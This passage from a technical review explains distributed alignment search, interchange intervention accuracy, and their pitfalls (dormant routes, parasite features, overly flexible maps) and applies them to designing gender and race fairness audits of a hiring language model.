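There is a shortcut, which is to let the network supply the expected answer. Take the base application, edit its signals of gender to match the source, run the network on the edited text without any swap, and record the answer. In symbols, with A(s) for the gender that the source conveys,

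$$y(b, s) \;=\; N\big(b_{A \leftarrow A(s)}\big).$$

If the base is Emily with five years of experience and the source is James with nine, the expected answer is the network's output for James with five. The alignment passes on this pair if replacing only the gender part of Emily's activation with the same part of James's produces that answer. In H, the answer then only has to be some function of gender and everything else, and the network's outputs on edited texts determine that function.

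The shortcut depends on the quality of the edits. If "James" also suggests a different social class from "Emily", the expected answers include the effect of class, and training will reward a subspace that carries class along with gender. The source also has to be a different application from the edited copy. If James had Emily's five years of experience and the rest of her text, copying the entire final-token activation after the last layer would reproduce the expected answer every time, so the score would not be evidence about gender. If the source has nine years instead, a swap that carries experience along with gender can give the wrong answer.

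### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange interventions swapped whole activations or chosen neurons, the individual numbers in a vector. DAS swaps directions instead. For a single direction v of length one, with $h_b$ and $h_s$ the activations on the base and the source, the patched activation is

$$h' \;=\; h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\,v.$$

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, the base is (3, 1), the source is (0, 2), and the attribute direction is (1, 1)/√2. The component along this direction is 4/√2 for the base and 2/√2 for the source. The difference is −2/√2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (−1, −1), which we add to the base to get the patched activation (2, 0). Its two numbers now have the same sum as in the source, 2, but the first still exceeds the second by 2, as in the base. Swapping a single neuron can't do this, since replacing the first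 number gives (0, 1) and replacing the second gives (3, 2).

For an attribute that needs k directions, DAS uses an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation into new coordinates. It replaces the first k coordinates with the source's and rotates back:

$$h' \;=\; R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_b + P_1\,R\,h_s\big).$$

Here $P_1$ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the reverse. Training looks for the R that makes the expected answers most probable after the swap, by minimising

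$$\mathcal{L}(R) \;=\; -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N\big(y(b,s)\,\big|\,b,\ \text{swap}_R(s)\big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts R a little at a time. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, so DAS changes only where the swap happens.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that computes "p and q" from two bits. Its two hidden units hold the bits rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both bits. The network adds the units, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing p should change the answer from false to true, but swapping the first hidden unit gives −0.26, which is false. Rotating the hidden units back by 20 degrees puts one bit in each coordinate, and swapping the first coordinate then gives 0.08, which is true. Someone who tested only individual neurons would have rejected the correct H.

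### Calculating IIA

IIA, the share of pairs that give the expected answer after the swap, depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set.

Many hiring decisions don't depend on gender even in a biased model, so picking test pairs at random will probably produce an unbalanced test set. Suppose a researcher holds out 200 pairs of applications, and the expected answer differs from the network's ordinary answer to the base on only 40 of them. A swap that has no effect matches the expected answer on the other 160 and scores 80%. A trained alignment that matches on 30 of the 40 and 150 of the 160 scores 90%, which seems a small improvement on doing nothing. If half the pairs had called for a change, the swap with no effect would have scored 50% and the trained one about 84%. Reporting the two groups separately (75% and 94% for the trained alignment) avoids this problem.

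Mueller and colleagues use facts about cities to test whether an intervention changes one attribute without changing others. They try to swap one attribute of a city, such as its continent, and ask about that attribute in half of the prompts. In the other half, they ask about a different attribute, such as the language, and the answer should stay the same. An alignment that changes nothing fails on the first half, and one that transfers all of the city's attributes fails on the second.

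The held-out pairs should also contain new material. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 scores, including the two perfect ones, are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they show that a suitable rotation exists but not how well it works on new pairs. In a language model, even a single direction has thousands of numbers to fit. For the hiring model, the safest test would hold out first names and application styles as well as individual applications. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan used DAS to find race subspaces in Gemma, but changing the prompt format could alter the representation.

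### How the methods compare

*MIB* compares DAS with several alternatives on small open models. The crudest swaps the whole vector. Another learns a mask that specifies which neurons to swap. A mask can also select from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. The autoencoder learns this dictionary without being given a high-level variable, and researchers hope that single features will correspond to single concepts.

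The table gives IIA in per cent for four variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right option, multiple choice (Gemma-2 2B) | Continent of a city (Llama-3.1-8B) | Carried one in addition (Llama-3.1-8B) | Letter of the answer, science questions (Gemma-2 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) | 88 (94) |
| Neuron mask | 63 (84) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) | 82 (99) |
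| Mask over autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) | 70 (89) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) | 63 (100) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, since only DAS uses H to construct its directions, while the other methods use H only to choose among existing features. More surprisingly, autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons, despite much work on making them interpretable. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively over the baselines' settings, so some of the gaps could narrow.

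The whole-vector row shows why the best layer's score can mislead. Swapping the whole vector gave a perfect score for the answer letter in one layer, presumably because the vector there already held little besides the answer. It did much worse on a city's continent, where the swap had to leave the city's other attributes unchanged. Gender in a job application is more like the continent, because an alignment has to separate it from qualifications that the network may represent in the same vector.

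DAS does not always score highest. On the carry-the-one variable in Gemma-2 2B, it scored 35% at its best layer, compared with 43% for the neuron mask, and Mueller and colleagues considered all the results for that model to be at chance. They suggest the models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

### Subspace size and controls

Standard DAS requires choosing k, the number of directions, which means a manual search, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. Larger subspaces usually score higher on the training pairs. In the equality network, first-layer IIA rose from 88% at an intervention size of 1 to 97% at 2 and 100% at 8. But when k equals the vector's length, DAS swaps the whole vector, which also transfers the applicant's experience. On a test set that penalises this, the score should rise with k and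 then fall.

Even an attribute with only two categories may need more than one direction. Wu and colleagues make this point about the order of names in GPT-2, and they also tried Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. For race, a single direction would place all the groups in order along one line, and a network seems unlikely to store them that way.

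Random controls show how much of a score the search itself could have produced. The simplest control swaps a random subspace of the same size at the same site, which gives a baseline score for comparison with the trained subspace. A stricter control repeats the whole training on a network with random weights. When Geiger and colleagues did this for the equality task, DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take these results as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the results also mean that a very wide layer gives the search more accidental structure to exploit.

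A score that beats these controls does not rule out a second copy of gender elsewhere in the network. If the expected answers come from the network itself, the score is also weak evidence of how strongly gender affects them, because an alignment can match small effects as well as large ones. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions does not by itself show where a variable is represented. The location comes from the alignment, and researchers have long disputed whether DAS finds locations that the network uses.

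### Dormant routes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted output through a route that is normally inactive. Their smallest example has one input x and three hidden units that hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The third supplies the whole output because the second, which they call dormant, is connected to the output but always 0.

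Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that excludes the third unit, also gives 5. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5), so this swap adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1), for an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The result looks exactly like a successful swap of the variable, even though the swap took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and changed the output through the dormant second unit.

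Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained DAS on the hidden activations inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. There are 3,072 of these activations, and a matrix converts them into the MLP's 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the outputs. The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, with 100% meaning that the preference was gone.

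- Inside the MLP, the DAS direction reduced the preference by 46.7%. After they removed the part that the output matrix ignores, the reduction was 13.5%. Swapping all the hidden activations slightly strengthened the preference.
- In the residual stream after layer 8, the DAS direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model now favoured the wrong name. Removing the part that the relevant attention heads ignore left 127.5%, and swapping the whole vector gave 123.6%.

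Removing numbers that can't affect the MLP's output destroyed most of the effect, which should not have happened if the MLP carried the variable. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's behaviour. They expect such directions in every MLP layer between two parts of a network where one passes a feature to the other.

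Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion", partly because the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of pairs, although GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. They would call that a failure to find anything. The preference measure can change substantially while the answer stays the same. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the measure records a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and replied that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so three with this much influence would together change the answer. The choice of measure depends on the purpose. For a hiring model that outputs yes or no, changed answers matter most, but a component that moves the probability halfway would still be worth knowing about.

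Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair has to produce only one known answer, so it fits a trivial H that returns the source's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts. Their criticism seems right, and it applies equally to training on a handful of names.

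They argue more generally that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone is the direction (0, 0, 1). Since the output weights are (0, 2, 1), this direction splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The proposed test would therefore classify the third unit as an illusion, even though it is the one unit that produces the output.

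That calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its short length. The swap formula assumes a direction of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would enlarge the supposed illusion, but rescaling actually shrinks it. Their example therefore doesn't refute the test, but it doesn't validate the test either, because the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, so its weights can use only one direction, and it is too small to settle the question. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between its genuine and illusory directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden units can exchange their roles.

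The two sides agree about the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues changed the answer on 74.8% of pairs and Wu and colleagues on about 70%. The residual stream carries everything that a token position passes to later layers, so no earlier component can bypass a swap made there. A search for gender is better justified in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

### Parasite features

Using the residual stream doesn't fully protect against this problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues generalise it from their imagined gender neuron to any two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. An alignment that links the two produces what they call a parasite feature.

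They tested this on Pythia-1b, a small open language model, with the invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Every subject was singular, so a model that knows English does not follow this rule. Ordinary DAS with one direction had some effect in the residual stream but did not match the rule consistently. They then allowed a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation and then applies any invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. With a pure rotation, a swap measures the difference between source and base along a direction and adds it back along the same direction. The extra transformation lets the swap measure the difference mostly along one direction and add a larger change mostly along another. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly changed the probabilities of singular and plural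 verbs.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two groups of inputs are tightly clustered and far enough apart compared with the push required for the output. They prove a similar theorem for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

The same flexible map also found the carried one in a two-dimensional subspace of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed to isolate it in the benchmark. But deleting that subspace only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the subspace to carry ones, but not proof, because the researchers note that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

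Another check is to move an activation to many points in the two-dimensional plane and record the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. In the parasitic cases, the two groups differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, and both groups lay in a region where the output did not change.

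Any hiring model probably has a direction that separates applications from men and women, as probes regularly find, and another that can turn a no into a yes. If a researcher wrote an H in which women need more experience than men, training could link the two directions even in a network that ignored gender. Taking the expected answers from the network rather than from H gives some protection. When the network ignores gender, editing the name never changes its answer, so no training pair rewards the link. When the network does respond to gender, a subspace that links the two directions could still imitate the effect without lying on the route that produces it. Deleting the subspace would help to check whether it carries the real effect. If it does, the gap between the answers for Emily's original and edited applications should shrink more than it does after deleting random subspaces.

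### How flexible can the map be?

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate a variable from everything else in the activation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. One could use any reversible function φ, swap some of the coordinates of φ(h) and then apply the inverse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided that

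- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that no two inputs share an activation. Each activation then identifies its input completely, so a sufficiently complicated φ can act as a lookup table. It can identify the base and the source, look up the answer that the algorithm requires, and choose a patched activation that makes the network output that answer. This means φ implements the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to output each answer.

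The experiments went further than the theorem by finding alignments in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as the map and repeated the search for name order on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned to complete the sentences, but the map still aligned the algorithm to them. It reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. On the equality task, it scored over 80% on an untrained network, and the fall in IIA that Geiger and colleagues had found in deeper layers disappeared. That fall therefore reflected the choice of map rather than where the network stores the variable.

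These maps generalised to new sentences, so an ordinary split into training and test pairs would not have exposed them. The IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. This is a strong reason to hold out names in fairness work.

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting φ to linear functions when there is reason to believe the network represents the variable linearly. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, whereas the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. They admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned some of the task. Where linearity is in doubt, they recommend examining how the score changes as the map becomes more complex.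 Researchers who study probes faced the same difficulty earlier, and their methods include measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

Researchers disagree about how general the map from activations to a causal variable should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. The same paper mentions neuroscientists who think that even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. *Parasite Features* supports their view, because replacing a rotation with a slightly more general linear map was enough to produce a variable that the network didn't use. A rotation with few directions seems the best default for gender.

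A strict map can miss some representations of an attribute. If a rotation finds no gender subspace in the hiring model, the network may not use gender, or it may represent gender in a form that no rotation can separate from the rest of the application. Editing the name on the application and comparing the model's answers can at least show whether there is an effect to find.

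## Testing whether the alignment holds across inputs

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over pairs of inputs, so it can hide a pattern in the failures. Suppose a researcher tests an alignment for gender in the hiring model on ten applications, swapping the gender part of the activation between every two of them. The applications fall into a group of six and a group of four, and a swap gives the expected answer when both applications are in the same group and fails otherwise. The larger group has 15 pairs and the smaller one has 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs succeed and the IIA is 47%.

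An alignment that failed at random on about half the pairs would also score 47%, but it would call for a different response. Random failure suggests that the site or the high-level model H is wrong, whereas grouped failure suggests that the alignment may suit each kind of application separately and that H leaves out whatever distinguishes them, such as the format of the résumé. Even with only ten inputs, we can tell the two cases apart by checking which pairs succeeded. If 21 successes fell at random among the 45 pairs, a group of six inputs whose 15 pairs all succeeded would appear less than once in 30,000 tries.

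### Mapping where an alignment works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a method. They call two inputs i and j interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions give the answer that H predicts:

$$N_{\Pi(Z) \leftarrow \Pi(Z)(i)}(j) = H_{Z \leftarrow Z(i)}(j) \quad\text{and}\quad N_{\Pi(Z) \leftarrow \Pi(Z)(j)}(i) = H_{Z \leftarrow Z(j)}(i).$$

If H has several variables, this must hold for each of them. The researchers then draw a graph with a dot for every input and a line between every two inputs that are interchange-consistent. The alignment works perfectly on a set of inputs when a line joins every pair of dots in the set, which is called a clique.

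Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large graph. Requiring a perfect clique would also let a few failures break up an otherwise good region. Li and colleagues therefore look for sets in which lines join at least 98% of the pairs. A set of ten or fewer must still be perfect, because one failure among 45 pairs leaves 97.8%. Their search starts from an input with many lines and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the set most densely connected, until any addition would take it below 98%. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the largest set. It can then remove that set and look for another among the remaining inputs.

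The sets score well because the search picked them for their successes. So the last step is to train a classifier to predict an input's set from its features, and to test it on inputs the search never used. The features can be human-written labels, such as résumé format, or numbers from inside the network, such as sparse autoencoder features.

Before testing the alignment, Li and colleagues discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap is evidence against the alignment rather than an ordinary mistake by the network. An audit of a hiring model can't use this filter because there are no known correct answers to compare the model's outputs with.

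### A missing variable, a middle position and a city's language

The simplest of the paper's three experiments used GPT-2, fine-tuned to evaluate a logical formula about six tokens. The correct output is "(a and b) or c", where a means that the third and fifth tokens differ, b that the first and sixth differ, and c that the second and fourth match. The network got 99.7% of test cases right. The researchers deliberately started with an H whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a site in layer 7 that seemed to carry the answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

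The graph split the inputs into two sets, according to whether "a and b" was true. When "a and b" is false, the answer equals c, so a site that carries only c appears to carry the answer. The score fits this explanation. Each of a, b and c is true half the time, so "a and b" is true for a quarter of the inputs. If the site carried exactly c, every swap within a set would succeed, and these make up 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of all swaps. A swap between the sets would succeed only when c is true of the source, which adds half of the remaining 37.5%, for a total of 81%, close to the measured 78%.

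To fix this, Li and colleagues added "a and b" to H as a separate variable. They then repeated the procedure on an earlier site that partly matched the new variable, and the inputs split again, this time according to a. They recovered the whole formula in two rounds. They also showed that the network does not use the logically equivalent formula "(a or c) and (b or c)".

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, received ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?". In H, the model first finds the position of the sentence that mentions the cup, then retrieves the person from that position. Only 24% of pairs were interchange-consistent. The well-connected set contained mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last, while the failures mostly involved the six in between.

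Sorting new inputs by position alone gave a region in which 90% of swaps worked and 81% of pairs were consistent. The second figure is lower because a pair is consistent only if both of its swaps work, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. Sorting by autoencoder features raised the figures to 98% and 97%, so the boundary depends on more than position.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found the same weakness, and a way to repair it, in lists of 20 sentences, where position explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list. They identified two other mechanisms by swapping activations between texts chosen so that each of the three mechanisms predicts a different answer. Suppose the base text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and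 the question is about Ann. If the activation swapped in from the source carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the base. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it carries a direct pointer to the source's answer, "pie". The model mixed all three, relying more on the name and the pointer in the middle of the list. A causal model with all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the network's next-token predictions.

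The third experiment is closest in form to an audit, because Li and colleagues tried to isolate one attribute from others stored in the same place. They used a version of DAS to search Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that carries a city's language but not its country, continent, latitude, longitude or time zone. On held-out pairs the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were interchange-consistent. Nearly every dense region came from a single language. English-speaking cities formed one set and Spanish-speaking cities another, each with an IIA of around 98%, while swaps between languages mostly failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups instead of representing language in general.

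Even that may be too generous, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", and a swap that did nothing would also pass. The 98% is therefore no evidence that the subspace encodes language.

The same problem can arise in the hiring model. Suppose that the six applications in the opening example came from women and the four from men, and that gender decided every answer. A swap between two applications should then change the answer only if one came from a woman and the other from a man. An alignment whose swaps had no effect would pass on every pair within a group and fail on every pair between groups, so it would score 47% and produce two perfect regions. A region is therefore evidence for a gender alignment only if it contains both women and men, including pairs for which the swap should change the answer.

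These experiments concerned a logical formula, people filling containers and the languages of cities, not fairness. Nearly all the hypotheses had a single variable, and Li and colleagues expect large regions to be harder to find when several variables interact, as gender and qualifications probably do in hiring.

### Using different high-level models for different inputs

When an alignment works on only some inputs, a different H may fit the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note that an explanation with a 70% success rate could be mostly right or completely misleading. Geiger and colleagues' 2021 work had dealt with this by finding the largest set of inputs with no failures. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid because a single failed swap excludes an input. They instead divide the inputs among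 several high-level models, each of which needs to be accurate only on its own share.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, DAS could find each number separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In between, several hypotheses were partly right, including that the network had added the first two numbers and kept the third separate. A combined model could, for example, represent the network as adding the first two numbers first when the first number is 3 or less, adding the last two first when the first number is between 4 and 6, and computing the total directly otherwise.

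The last of these is what the paper calls the trivial model. It claims nothing about intermediate steps, so it is always accurate, and anyone can reach 100% by assigning every input to it. To prevent this from looking like success, Pîslar and colleagues also measure coverage, which they call strength:

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

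The researchers set a minimum IIA, and a greedy search assigns as many inputs as it can to the non-trivial models without going below it. Lowering the minimum increases coverage. In the opening example, one model could cover all ten applications with an IIA of 47%, or only the group of six with an IIA of 100%.

The clearest gains came from a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with only 64 possible inputs. When the minimum was 100%, one combination of models covered 75% of the inputs and another covered 88%, while none of the individual models they were compared with covered more than half. When the minimum was 80%, every model covered every input, so combining them made no difference. An auditor who accepted 80% would therefore have seen no reason to look for regions.

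Two features of the method limit its use in hiring. Pîslar and colleagues could list every input and record which model it belongs to, but an employer needs a rule for assigning new applications. The search also measures accuracy only on swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. If it assigned women's applications to one model and men's to another, swaps between Emily and James would not count towards the score, even though those are the swaps that matter for fairness.

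### When one value covers names with different effects

A region can also fail because a high-level variable, like total cholesterol, lumps together things with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss the general requirement, the abstract invariance condition. It says that all low-level ways of setting a high-level value must have the same effect. Write τ for the map from low-level values to high-level ones, and f(v, u) for what follows from the low-level value v when the background factors are u. Then

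$$\tau(v_1) = \tau(v_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau\big(f(v_1, u)\big) = \tau\big(f(v_2, u)\big) \qquad \text{for every } u.$$

Because of the τ on the right-hand side, two names can produce different activations throughout the network and still satisfy the condition, as long as every variable in H, including the answer, has the same value for both.

An example with invented numbers shows a violation. Suppose H has a variable for race, and we test it with two names common among Black Americans, Jamal and Darnell. The hiring model gives an application a 60% chance of a yes when it is signed Greg, 45% when it is signed Jamal, and 58% when it is signed Darnell. An employer who accepts anything above 50% would reject Jamal and accept Darnell, so setting race to "Black" has no definite effect on the answer. An auditor who used only the name Darnell would report a drop of 2 percentage points, while one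 who used only Jamal would report a drop of 15.

Real names vary like this. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested 60 first names in ColBERTv2, a model that scores how well a document matches a search query. Kong checked how well each name's effect on the score matched the average effect of other names of the same race and gender. For function words in the query, such as "who" and "is", the group average explained about 11% of the variation between names. For content words, such as the profession, it explained none. The names' letter sequences explained about 13% of the variation for function words, slightly more than the group average. Kong warns against concluding that the cause is spelling rather than race, because the two are correlated.

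Class is another likely reason. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), people associate a name less strongly with its racial group if it is common among highly educated mothers. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), language models agreed on the race that each name in the test suggested but not on the status. One model rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower status and another rated none of them that way, compared with 56% for a panel of people. So the same list of names can satisfy the condition in one model and violate it in another.

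An ordinary IIA test can miss the violation. Suppose the expected answer is computed by putting the source's own name into the base application, and is no for Jamal and yes for Darnell. A subspace that stores individual names will reproduce both answers and score perfectly, even though H has only one value for both men. A direct test is to hold the base application fixed, take the race part of the activation from sources with many different names of the same race, and check that the answer stays the same.

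If the alignment doesn't hold across inputs, one option is to give H another variable, such as perceived class. For cases where H must omit the finer distinction, Xia and Bareinboim propose a projected abstraction. In their example, one cheap insurance plan pays 90% of claims and another pays 10%, so the effect of buying "a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Their solution keeps "cheap" as a variable and treats the choice between the two plans as random, with probabilities taken from the population. If one company sells the better cheap plan four times as often as the worse one, its cheap plans pay on average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74% of claims. At a second company with the opposite mix, they pay 26%.

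For the hiring model, this would mean reporting the effect of race as an average over names, weighted by how common each name is among applicants. If nine in ten of the men were called Darnell, the average drop would be 3.3 points. This average is well defined, but it would change with the mix of names in the applicant pool. It also doesn't describe what happens to Jamal, which is a serious drawback because counterfactual fairness is a claim about individuals.

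### Do internal mechanisms predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

An employer will receive applications unlike any in the audit. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs helps predict if the model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks and altered the inputs in ways that should not matter, such as adding typing errors, rewording the question or changing dollars to lira.

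The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions in a new way. In the simplest case, H has one variable between the input and the answer. The researchers take that variable's value from the new input and insert it into several familiar inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then repeats the answer it gave to the new input, that answer probably came through the usual mechanism. Otherwise, it probably came about differently and is more likely to be wrong.

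Huang and colleagues measured how often each method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 kinds of unfamiliar input, and its average was 13.84% higher than earlier methods' average. On a task of completing sentences about two people, with names from another language, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence. On a task with prices in lira, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631. Probes that used parts of the activation with no causal role often did well on familiar inputs and much worse on unfamiliar ones.

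Sites with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a very high IIA but predicted poorly. The researchers attribute this to the model computing those variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A near-perfect IIA on the test set is therefore not enough to show that an alignment will be informative about new inputs.

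This evidence concerns correctness rather than fairness, and it requires familiar inputs with known right answers. Still, an auditor could adapt the technique to check an individual application by inserting its gender value into applications from a region where the alignment works well, then seeing whether the answers change as they do for other applicants of that gender. If they don't, the alignment probably does not cover the new application.

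### A procedure for a fairness audit

Li and colleagues' graph can reveal regions that nobody thought of, but an audit should also start with a list of where the alignment is likely to fail. For the hiring model, that list should include at least four factors.

| Factor | Levels to report separately | What a failure at one level may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Each combination of race and gender, and each direction of swap | H lacks a variable for the combination, or the swap works only one way |
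| Name | At least ten names per group, some of them absent from training | The site stores individual names, or some names also suggest class |
| Template | Prose, bulleted list, different wordings of the question | The network represents the attribute differently in each format |
| Qualification level | Clear rejection, borderline, clear acceptance | The site also carries experience, or gender changes how the network interprets it |

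Templates deserve attention because the race subspace that Nguyen and Tan found with prose prompts did not carry over to a bulleted list. The job matters too, and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) recommends validating the model and the decision rule together for each one. It tested 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names and found no overall association between surname category and score, but individual scores could diverge sharply.

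The factors should be fully crossed, so that every name appears with every template and every level of qualification. Otherwise, a difference in qualifications can look like an effect of the name. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which compared different wordings of a hiring prompt, applicants with Black-associated names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the study had paired those names with weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 before the change of wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

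Four groups of ten names, four templates and three levels of qualification make 480 applications. Swapping in both directions between every pair takes 229,920 runs. That is a lot, but it is practical for a small model. Li and colleagues did the same with 512 prompts in the container experiment. The auditor can then report IIA for every combination of levels, again separating the pairs whose expected answer changes. There may be hardly any such pairs at the clear rejection and clear acceptance levels, so a high score there would mean little.

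The number of runs overstates the amount of evidence, because the runs reuse the same 40 names. Kong makes this point about 55,440 name swaps built from 60 names. To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor should resample whole names and templates instead of individual pairs, and repeat the analysis with each name left out in turn.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. First, an audit needs some edits that change the text without changing the attribute, to show how much of the response is due to any change at all. Kong found that replacing names with invented strings moved the score by 13.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for real names. The second control is a failure introduced on purpose, to check that the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their analysis this way by adding artificial disparities to a set of rankings. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48,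 but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An auditor of an alignment could likewise replace the trained subspace with a random one for a few names, then check that those names show up as a failed region.

When the alignment fails in a region of inputs, the easiest explanation to check is that badly edited applications produced the wrong expected answers. If they did, the auditor should replace those pairs. Otherwise, the auditor should look for what the failed inputs have in common and add it to H, as Li and colleagues did with "a and b". A failure confined to one template may need a separate alignment at a different site. The auditor should test any repair on new names and templates, because anyone who examines dozens of combinations will find some that fail or recover by chance.

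In some regions of the input space, attempts to repair the alignment will fail. The auditor can then restrict the claim to the inputs where the alignment works, state what share of the applicant pool they cover, and use a classifier to identify the remaining applications. For those, the auditor can still edit the name and compare the model's answers. The auditor needs to report coverage for each group as well as overall. If the alignment works for 90% of applicants but Black women make up most of the other 10%, the audit has left out people it may have been meant to protect.

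## What an alignment proves about fairness

Suppose an alignment for inferred gender were exact, so that swapping the aligned site gave the answer that the high-level model H predicts for every base and every source. Zur argues that one could then make the network counterfactually fair by overwriting the aligned site with the same fixed value for every application. This argument is the main theoretical link between causal abstraction and fairness, but it works for only some fixed values.

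### The proof for a value that an application produces

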